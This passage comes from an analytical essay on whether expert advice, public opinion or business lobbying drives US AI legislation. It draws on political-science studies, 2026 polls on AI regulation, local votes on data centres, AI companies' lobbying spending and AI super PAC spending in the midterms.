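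The result is even weaker evidence about policy insiders. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns notes is what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires had much of the influence they detected, but ordinary polls reach too few of them to test the idea. None of the data separate out congressional aides, officials or think-tank researchers, so a dentist and a former under secretary of defence with the same income count equally. If insiders shape policy, they probably do so through what they know and whom they advise, and researchers have studied that influence separately.

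### When experts agree

The political scientist Peter Haas set out the standard theory of expert influence in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines and countries, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal.

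In Haas's account, politicians facing an unfamiliar technical problem turn to specialists because they don't know what will happen if they do nothing, or even where their own interests lie. The specialists define the problem and narrow the choice of solutions. Their influence lasts if they then take jobs in ministries and agencies, where they can keep pressing for the same policy after politicians have lost interest.

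Haas had studied this process in the Mediterranean, where governments agreed in the 1970s to limit pollution of the sea. Countries such as Algeria and Egypt, which had been wary of the plan, became stronger supporters after marine scientists and their allies gained positions in government. This fits the theory, but a government that already wanted cleaner water might have been more willing to hire them. Case studies like this one can trace how advice travelled through a government, but they can't show what the government would have done without it.

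AI specialists only partly meet Haas's conditions. Many share a worry about advanced systems, and politicians are uncertain. But the specialists disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what evidence would settle the question. The national security experts whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed were similarly divided over which rules they wanted. If Haas is right, politicians who hear conflicting advice can choose the experts who support what they already prefer.

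### Experiments with evidence

Experiments can show whether information changes policy because they randomly assign who receives it. The best example is *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), for which the economists Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini worked with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after learning them. They gave more weight to larger studies, but on average did not distinguish between research from rich and developing countries.

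In the second experiment, the researchers invited a random selection of mayors to a short session on tax reminder letters, a cheap measure that earlier studies had found effective. More than a year later, they asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. Attending the session made adoption about 10 percentage points more likely, an increase of roughly a third. Because the invitations were random, this is good evidence that the research caused the change.

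It is also close to the easiest possible case. A mayor can introduce reminder letters without asking a legislature, the letters cost little and bring in money, and no industry lobbies against them. Even so, hearing the evidence did not lead most of the mayors to adopt the policy.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, followed 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials with a team of behavioural scientists. The trials tested changes to official messages, such as a clearer letter about an unpaid bill. Afterwards, the cities adopted the tested message in only 27% of cases.

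The strongest predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending some version of the message before the trial. Cities adopted the new version 67% of the time if they had, compared with 12% if the trial introduced an entirely new message. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. Staff who already send a monthly letter can replace its text, while a new letter needs a budget and someone to take charge of it. Stronger trial results did little to raise the odds of adoption, and the city characteristics that the researchers examined also made little difference.

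The adoption rates are counts, but the explanation for them is correlational, because the researchers did not choose at random which trials would use an existing message, and cities may have cared more about those programmes to begin with. Still, 27% is low given that the cities had agreed to the trials and faced little obvious opposition. If inertia works the same way in Washington, experts should find it easier to get AI testing added to an existing agency's duties than to persuade Congress to create a new regulator.

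Personal contact with experts can change what members of Congress propose. In an experiment reported in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Max Crowley, Taylor Scott and colleagues randomly chose congressional offices to put in touch with researchers on child and family policy. Staff in those offices came to value research more as a way of understanding problems, and the bills their members introduced made more use of it. The study did not test whether this contact makes a bill more likely to pass.

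### Which party uses the science

Experts' influence also depends on their audience. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (2025), by Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang, traces the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks cited between 1995 and 2021. It reports that documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled ones, and that left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones.

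The two sides also cite mostly different papers, with only about one in twenty cited by both. In an accompanying survey of people who work in and around policymaking, 96% of Democrats said they trusted scientists to produce accurate and unbiased knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans.

These are correlations, and a citation does not show that research changed anyone's mind, since a committee may decide first and look for supporting papers afterwards. Republicans may also rely more on business people, lawyers or military officers, whose advice seldom appears in journals, so the figures do not show that they ignore all experts. But the gap suggests that a consensus among academic researchers will not automatically reach both parties. This matters for AI because most federal bills need votes from both parties to pass the Senate.

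### How advice reaches Congress

Expert advice reaches Congress by several routes. Committees invite specialists to testify, although the majority party chooses most of the witnesses. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, also assesses new technologies. Congress can commission longer studies from the National Academies, a group of private scientific societies. Some congressional offices take on scientists and engineers for a year or so through fellowships, many of them funded by outside organisations.

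For 23 years Congress also had its own agency for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Six senators and six representatives sat on the office's board, divided equally between the parties. Committees asked for studies, and the staff prepared them with help from panels that included independent experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The reports set out several policy options and the likely results of each, but did not recommend one. The office produced about 750 reports and other studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

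Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in 1994. The following year they stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year, as part of a wider cut to Congress's own budget. Critics said that its reports took too long, often more than a year, and that other bodies could do the same work. Some Republicans also resented its sceptical studies of Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the office had survived for so long by staying neutral. Neutrality made it useful to both parties, but it also meant that few members cared enough to fight for it.

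Congress could still get technical advice after it closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, but it lost a permanent staff who could spend a year on one technology and a board through which both parties helped choose what to study. Members who want that kind of analysis now depend more on think tanks, universities and companies, many of which want a particular result. Researchers can't tell how many laws would have been different if the office had stayed open, because Congress also cut its committee staff by about a third at the time and party leaders were gaining power over committees.

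The Government Accountability Office took over some of the Office of Technology Assessment's work and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Many scientists still wanted the old office back. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so reopening it would require only money. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to do so, but the final spending law left the money out.

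## The case that lawmakers act when voters care

Few voters had heard of the Office of Technology Assessment, so members of Congress could close it without fearing for their seats. Many political scientists think this fear explains more of what legislators do than expert advice or elite opinion does. In their view, politicians follow the public on issues that can lose them votes, and on other issues they can listen to donors, party leaders or nobody. If so, insiders' support for AI rules will achieve little until enough voters care about AI that legislators could lose their seats by ignoring it.

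The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003). Public opinion influenced policy in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers had measured its effect, and the influence was substantial in at least a third. The influence was greater on salient issues. It also stayed strong after researchers accounted for interest groups, parties and elites, which is hard to reconcile with Gilens and Page's finding that average citizens have almost no independent influence.

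In 2006, however, Burstein argued that estimates like these were too high. Researchers rely on polls, and pollsters mostly ask about subjects that already interest the public, where politicians are most likely to follow public opinion. Congress also decides many questions that pollsters never ask about.

### The public as a thermostat

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien described how voters could steer policy without knowing much about it in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the setting and calls for heat until the two match. In Wlezien's model, the public does the same with policy:

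R = P* − P

P is the amount of policy the government now supplies, such as the size of the defence budget, and P* is the amount the public would like. R is the difference between them, which represents the public's demand for more or less. Few people could name their ideal defence budget, so pollsters can't easily measure P*, but they can estimate R by asking whether the government is doing too much, too little or about the right amount.

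Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 100, and the public wants 60 but current rules are at 20. The gap is 40, so many people say the government is doing too little. To win their votes, politicians tighten the rules and close a quarter of the gap in the first year, which brings strictness to 30. The gap is now 30, so fewer people ask for stricter rules, although nobody has changed their mind about the ideal level. Closing a quarter of the remaining gap the next year brings strictness to 37.5, and demand for stricter rules falls again. If the government goes past 60, people start to ask for looser rules.

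Wlezien found this pattern most clearly in US defence spending. After budgets rose, fewer Americans wanted them to rise further, and later budgets tended to move in the direction people wanted. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found similar patterns in the United States, Britain and Canada, and governments responded more in the areas that mattered most to the public. The model depends on voters noticing what the government has done, and on politicians believing that voters will act if it differs from what they wanted.

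The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks almost exactly the thermostat question about AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans the center surveyed in February and March said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. The share saying "too little" was 68% in June and July, a statistically insignificant change, according to the center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026). Most Americans want more regulation, but Congress has not passed it.

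The model fits a budget better than an AI law, because Congress can raise a budget by 2% but must either pass a bill or not. The model also implies that a weak AI law could relieve much of the pressure for a strong one, if voters notice that Congress has passed a law but not what it contains.

### States match their majorities about half the time

If politicians follow voters, policy should usually match what most voters want. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips tested this on 39 policies in all 50 states, in areas including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. National polls contain too few people from small states to show what voters there want. Lax and Phillips therefore used the polls to estimate how people of each age, sex, race and level of education in each state would answer, and weighted the estimates by the number of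 such people living there.

States were much more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, yet policy matched the majority's wishes only about half the time. Both results could occur if, for example, states adopted a policy only when support reached 70%. The most supportive states would have the policy, but states with 51% to 69% support would not, even though a majority wanted it.

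States followed majority opinion more often on issues that received more attention. This attention, or salience, was one of the three largest influences on how often policy matched opinion, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was. The finding supports the view that politicians respond when voters are watching, although the press may also cover an issue more because legislators are about to act on it. Many of the 39 policies were familiar controversies, so policy could match opinion less often on obscure issues. For AI, majority support is therefore a poor guide to whether a law will pass, even before counting the extra veto points in Congress.

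### Politicians misread their voters

Legislators can follow public opinion only if they know what it is. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014. They compared the politicians' guesses about opinion in their districts with estimates from polls on nine issues. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Republicans made larger errors, which exceeded 20 percentage points on some issues. Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators in those years, and Broockman and Skovron suspect that this skewed the politicians' perceptions.

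Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that congressional aides make similar mistakes. Other unelected insiders make different ones. For *The People Think What I Think* (2024), Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira surveyed more than 3,000 people such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists. The respondents' guesses about public opinion were about as inaccurate as the politicians', but did not lean consistently left or right. Respondents tended to assume that the public shared their own opinions, a tendency psychologists call the false consensus effect.

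These studies do not cover AI, but they suggest that an insider who worries about advanced AI may overestimate how many voters share that worry, while an aide who hears about AI mostly from technology companies may underestimate that number.

Legislators sometimes vote differently when they learn what their constituents want. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents about a spending proposal and sent the results for each district to a randomly chosen group of state legislators. Those legislators were much more likely than colleagues who received nothing to vote as their constituents wanted. This is some of the best evidence that public opinion can itself change votes. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 legislators access to polling on their own constituents, only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents'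 views afterwards. The New Mexico results concerned a single proposal that was about to come to a vote, which probably gave legislators more reason to use them.

### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

Polls give politicians who want votes little reason to oppose AI regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Only about half said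 the same of promoting innovation.

AI companies' prominent warnings in September do not explain the result. In February, before the warnings began, 63% of Americans had already chosen "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, found more lopsided answers. In that poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". 30% wanted US companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

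Most polls don't give respondents the arguments against regulation. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to correct this in a survey of 1,202 adults, published as *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Respondents read a briefing and then arguments for and against each proposal, which experts on both sides had reviewed. One proposal would require a government test for AI programs that make important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and health care.

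Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end 79% backed the test, almost the same as the 81% who had backed it in 2024. This is the best evidence that the public's support is more than a reflex, because it held up against counterarguments that most people found convincing. But the survey took place in August 2025 and concerned software that judges loan or job applications, so it doesn't show how people would weigh the arguments about frontier AI.

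### How the question changes the answer

In June, the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger oversight, asked the same 1,007 likely voters eight versions of a question about federal oversight. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support ranged from 59% to 78%. The highest figure came when voters chose between mandatory standards and a "no regulation" option that left users responsible for any illegal activity. Mandatory standards could easily beat that option, which few politicians would defend.

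Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports an even higher figure from the same month. Of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release and 11% opposed it, which leaves no one undecided. But when Verasight asked the same people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

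| Poll | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | National-security testing by the federal government | 59% | 23% |
| AI Policy Institute | Required review instead of voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards instead of no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | 9% |
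| Verasight | Independent review before release | 89% | 11% |

The group with the clearest interest in showing high support reported the lowest, so its sponsorship can't explain the differences in the table. Question format probably matters more, since people choose regulation less often when they can pick a reasonable alternative or say they are unsure. Sponsors still decide which questions to ask and which results to advertise. The institute's headline figure, 86% support for a guaranteed "off switch", comes from asking people to agree or disagree with a statement. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and this one mentioned no downside.

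The exact level of support for oversight is uncertain, but a clear majority favored it in every version of the question.

The parties also differ less on AI than on other subjects. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, though still 65 points. That may not last, because the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has stayed at about 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

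Voters also have trouble telling which party to reward. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party would do a good job. In a separate poll in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters doubted that the federal government can regulate AI properly. Someone who wants regulation but expects both parties to handle it badly has little reason to switch votes over it.

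### AI ranks low among voters' priorities

None of these questions measured how much AI mattered to people compared with other issues. Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In July, 28% of 1,200 adults named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. Fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI, and that share had not risen above 1% in any month since January.

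Gallup finished those interviews two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. AI received far more attention in the autumn, but it still did not become a leading issue in the November elections. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%, according to Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

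Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. People seem to want politicians to act on AI without basing their votes on the issue.

These rankings may understate AI's importance, because a worker who fears that software will take their job may name unemployment, and someone whose electricity bill has risen may name the cost of living. An issue can also rank low and still be risky for politicians to ignore. Nobody in Gallup's July sample named Social Security, the federal pension programme, but few members of Congress would dare to cut it.

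R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators worry about opinions voters don't yet hold strongly but might form if an opponent or a journalist drew attention to a vote. If he is right, Congress could act on AI before it becomes a leading issue, because members expect voters to blame them later. However, voters can blame a member more easily for a recorded vote to cut pensions than for a bill that never reached the floor. As long as party leaders keep AI bills from a vote, most members have no record on them to defend.

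### Whether anger over data centres carries over

Voters do care about one part of the AI industry, its data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over them in November, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. The results are striking even though places that hold such votes probably have more opposition than places that don't.

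Mills reports that the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) adds that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all campaigned on hard-line positions against data centres. These Democrats might have won anyway in a good year for their party.

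New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres within months of opposition becoming intense, which is what we would expect if lawmakers follow voters. But state officials can pause permits more easily than Congress can pass a law, so salience was not the only difference from AI safety.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys directly test whether anger over data centres is turning into demand for AI regulation. Between the spring and the summer, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. If that anger were spreading, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI should have risen too, but it barely changed. Expectations of AI's effect on the country also barely changed. Four months may be too short for the effect to appear, and the question about regulation did not measure how strongly people felt.

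Other results from the summer survey also suggest that people judge data centres and AI separately. Among those who used AI most, 29% expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of those who had not used it in the past month. But the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 60% and 64%.

Much of the opposition to data centres concerns their local effects. Respondents to Quinnipiac's March poll mainly cited electricity prices, water use and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported a data centre in their area, but 23% did if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it would add $50. A government could respond to these complaints by making the companies pay for new power lines,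 without testing any AI models.

Some opponents of local data centres may be objecting to AI itself. In an AI Policy Institute survey, 57% chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety rules. But the rules in that question also included job protections, such as retraining for workers, so the drop doesn't show how much safety rules mattered on their own.

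Jobs could be a stronger link, because people already connect them with AI itself. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Schiff's finding that Congress pays more attention to AI when the public discusses its economic side also supports this link. But legislators may respond to fears about jobs with retraining or rules on layoffs, which would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

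## The case that business lobbying decides

Legislators usually settle the choice between retraining workers and restricting models while drafting a bill, when few voters are watching. Companies follow the drafting closely because a single clause can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to them. Many political scientists and campaigners conclude that organised business decides what becomes law. In their view, a company may need only a hearing, a few well-placed allies and an issue that the public is ignoring. Their argument doesn't depend on companies bribing anyone or even changing anyone's mind.

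### What a donation buys

Campaign donors meet legislators more often than other people do. On its own, this is weak evidence that donations buy access, because people tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and donors might have gotten those meetings anyway. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with an experiment in the summer of 2013, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

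CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 House offices to ask for a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. All the offices belonged to representatives of one party who had not yet co-sponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen of the group's members, all campaign donors, had agreed to attend. The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones. In each set, the email to one randomly chosen office called the visitors "active political donors", and the email to the other two called them "concerned constituents".

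Of the 64 offices that heard about donors, 8 (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with 3 (2.4%) of the other 127. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Mentioning donations got the visitors more senior people, but it did not get them more meetings overall. Among the offices that heard about donors, 52% agreed to some kind of meeting, compared with 57% of the rest.

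Random assignment makes this study unusually good evidence that donations buy attention, although it rests on only 11 meetings with senior officials. It doesn't show what the attention achieves. Nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and the bill never came to a vote.

Whether donations change votes is much less clear. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2003 review which found that more than three-quarters of the research on campaign money was inconclusive or suggested the opposite. They also warn that researchers who count only the money spent may miss the influence a group has because of money it could spend but doesn't.

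### Free labour for allies

Companies donate the most to legislators who already agree with them, and the sums are small. If they were using donations to buy votes, they should give the most to undecided legislators. One study of farm groups put the price of a vote on the 1985 farm bill at about $180 in extra contributions. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, remark that legislators were practically giving their votes away at this price.

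Hall and Deardorff's theory is that lobbyists mostly help legislators do what the legislators already want to do. A member of Congress cares about many issues and has few staff, while a lobbyist works on one or two issues all year. The lobbyist can supply an analysis, a draft amendment, a speech and a count of likely votes. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, because the legislator's office has to put in some of its own time to use it.

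Suppose an aide works 40 hours a week, spends 10 of them on AI and makes one unit of progress per hour. A lobbyist then offers an hour of drafting for every hour the aide spends on AI. Each of the aide's hours on AI now yields two units, so the aide spends 15 hours on AI instead of 10. Progress on AI triples from 10 units to 30 and progress on everything else falls from 30 to 25, even though the member's opinions haven't changed.

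The theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, avoid opponents and seldom approach the undecided, which is roughly what researchers observe. It also predicts that they will favour allies who can get the most done, such as committee chairs and party leaders. Chairs and leaders can easily delay or kill a bill, so an industry that wants to stop an AI law may need only a few such allies.

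Groups without much money can offer the same help, and Hall and Deardorff note that think tanks which make no campaign donations get plenty of access. But companies can afford more lobbyists and know things about their own AI models that nobody else does.

Many scholars still describe lobbying as an exchange of money for policy. Serlin and You (2026) write that most accounts of lobbying over trade policy either assume such an exchange or leave the process unexplained, although much of the evidence on how lobbyists work conflicts with the exchange view. The subsidy theory fits that evidence better. But the main effect it predicts, extra effort by legislators who already agreed with the lobbyists, is hard to measure because nobody can observe how hard a legislator would have worked without the help.

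### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained when these advantages matter most. He compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands made their rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because the subject was technical, few voters cared, and politicians relied on the managers' expertise. Managers had much less control over the rules on executive pay, a subject that angered voters.

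Voters have strong opinions about data centres, but very few have opinions about how much computing power should bring a model under a testing rule, or how long a company should have to report an accident. If Culpepper is right, public anger could push Congress to pass an AI law while companies still shape the clauses that determine what it does.

### The richer side wins about half the time

The most thorough test of lobbyists' power, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), found much less of it than these mechanisms suggest. To avoid studying only famous scandals and successes, the researchers drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what clinical social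 workers could charge in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

They then grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into a "side", whether or not those people worked together, and counted 214 sides. On several measures of resources, including lobbying budgets and campaign donations, the richer side won between 45% and 56% of the time, about as often as it would by chance.

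Defenders of existing policy did far better. After four years, policy was the same on 58 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. Attention may have helped those who wanted change, since policy changed on 19 of the 34 most salient issues, compared with 21 of the other 64. But Baumgartner and colleagues' own test, which used four levels of salience, did not rule out chance.

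The president's position mattered more than money. The administration actively defended existing policy on 18 issues, and policy changed significantly on only one of these within two years and on three within four. This suggests that a federal AI law is less likely to pass while Donald Trump opposes it, whatever the companies want.

*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes one lobbying defeat. In 1999 telephone companies began lobbying to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. They had money, a former White House counsel as a lobbyist, nearly 100 allied groups and no organised opposition. The House passed the bill with only two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, the session ended, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut had disappeared.

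### How money can matter and still not predict the winner

These results seem to contradict Gilens and Page, who found that the positions of powerful interest groups predict policy even after accounting for the opinions of the public and the affluent. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that both findings can be right. A few entrenched groups may get much of what they want, while total spending on the two sides of an issue cancels out.

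The effect of money cancels out partly because rich groups often have poor allies. The phone companies recruited consumer groups, and drug companies have lobbied alongside AIDS activists for money to buy medicines. Everyone on a side wins or loses together, so a study of who wins can't show much difference between rich and poor allies. Opponents also spend more when the other side looks likely to win, and the most expensive fights are often the closest.

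Existing policy already reflects the results of earlier lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues cite student loans, on which banks collected fees while the government guaranteed repayment. The banks had won that arrangement years before and only had to keep it. If the policy stays the same, the banks keep their advantage, but this would not be counted as a victory in a tally of who changed policy. Having more resources than the other side helped both defenders and challengers of existing policy in the first two years, but after four years the effect had weakened for defenders and vanished for challengers.

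The sample also leaves out subjects on which nobody lobbied. According to a review of the book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, money at least gets a group a hearing, while the issues of the poor are missing from Congress's agenda. Business also beat labour unions on 9 of the 11 issues where they were on opposite sides, although it won only 9 of 16 against coalitions that included citizen groups. Those numbers are too small to prove much, but the AI industry's opponents look more like the citizen coalitions than the unions.

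Frontier AI began with few federal rules, so a company that wants to stay unregulated is defending existing policy, while one that wants Congress to preempt state laws is asking for change. By early December 2026 Congress had neither regulated frontier AI nor preempted state laws, as one would expect from Baumgartner and colleagues' findings. If the industry simply got what it wanted, preemption should have passed.

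### What AI companies spend on lobbying

AI companies have nonetheless increased their lobbying quickly. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

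Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI labs. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, puts spending for the first half of the year at about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft, both close to their usual level. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI almost doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Anthropic also overtook Nvidia in the second quarter, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade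 associations spent $20 million in the first quarter.

These totals don't measure opposition to AI rules. Google and Meta also lobby on privacy, competition and tax, and the disclosure reports don't break down spending by subject or show which side a company took. Anthropic publicly supports more oversight, so part of the increase may have paid for lobbying in favour of regulation. Companies also have many bills to lobby on. POGO cites a count by the American Action Forum, a nonprofit, of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress.

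Lobbying budgets also leave out other kinds of influence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 direct advocacy, and 10 influence over academic research. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The study is a useful record of what experts worried about before AI companies had super PACs, but it doesn't measure how much the companies achieved.

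### AI super PACs in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Reports on the 2026 midterms often cite $250 million in super PAC spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries combined. Crypto accounted for about $170 million of that, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which takes the figure from White's tracker.

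Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors, including gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors. The center says the donors are copying the crypto industry, which built a huge fund to punish its critics and reward its friends in both parties.

Unlike the crypto industry, AI donors fund two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions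 more to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money did not go to elections.

The two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District. One candidate there was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Stan's figures, which add up to slightly more than Sledge's, show that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed a prominent opponent without gaining an obvious ally.

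After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, listed the competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. The AI money in those races, some of it spent during the primaries, was as follows:

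| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for and $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Democrat |
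| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Democrat |
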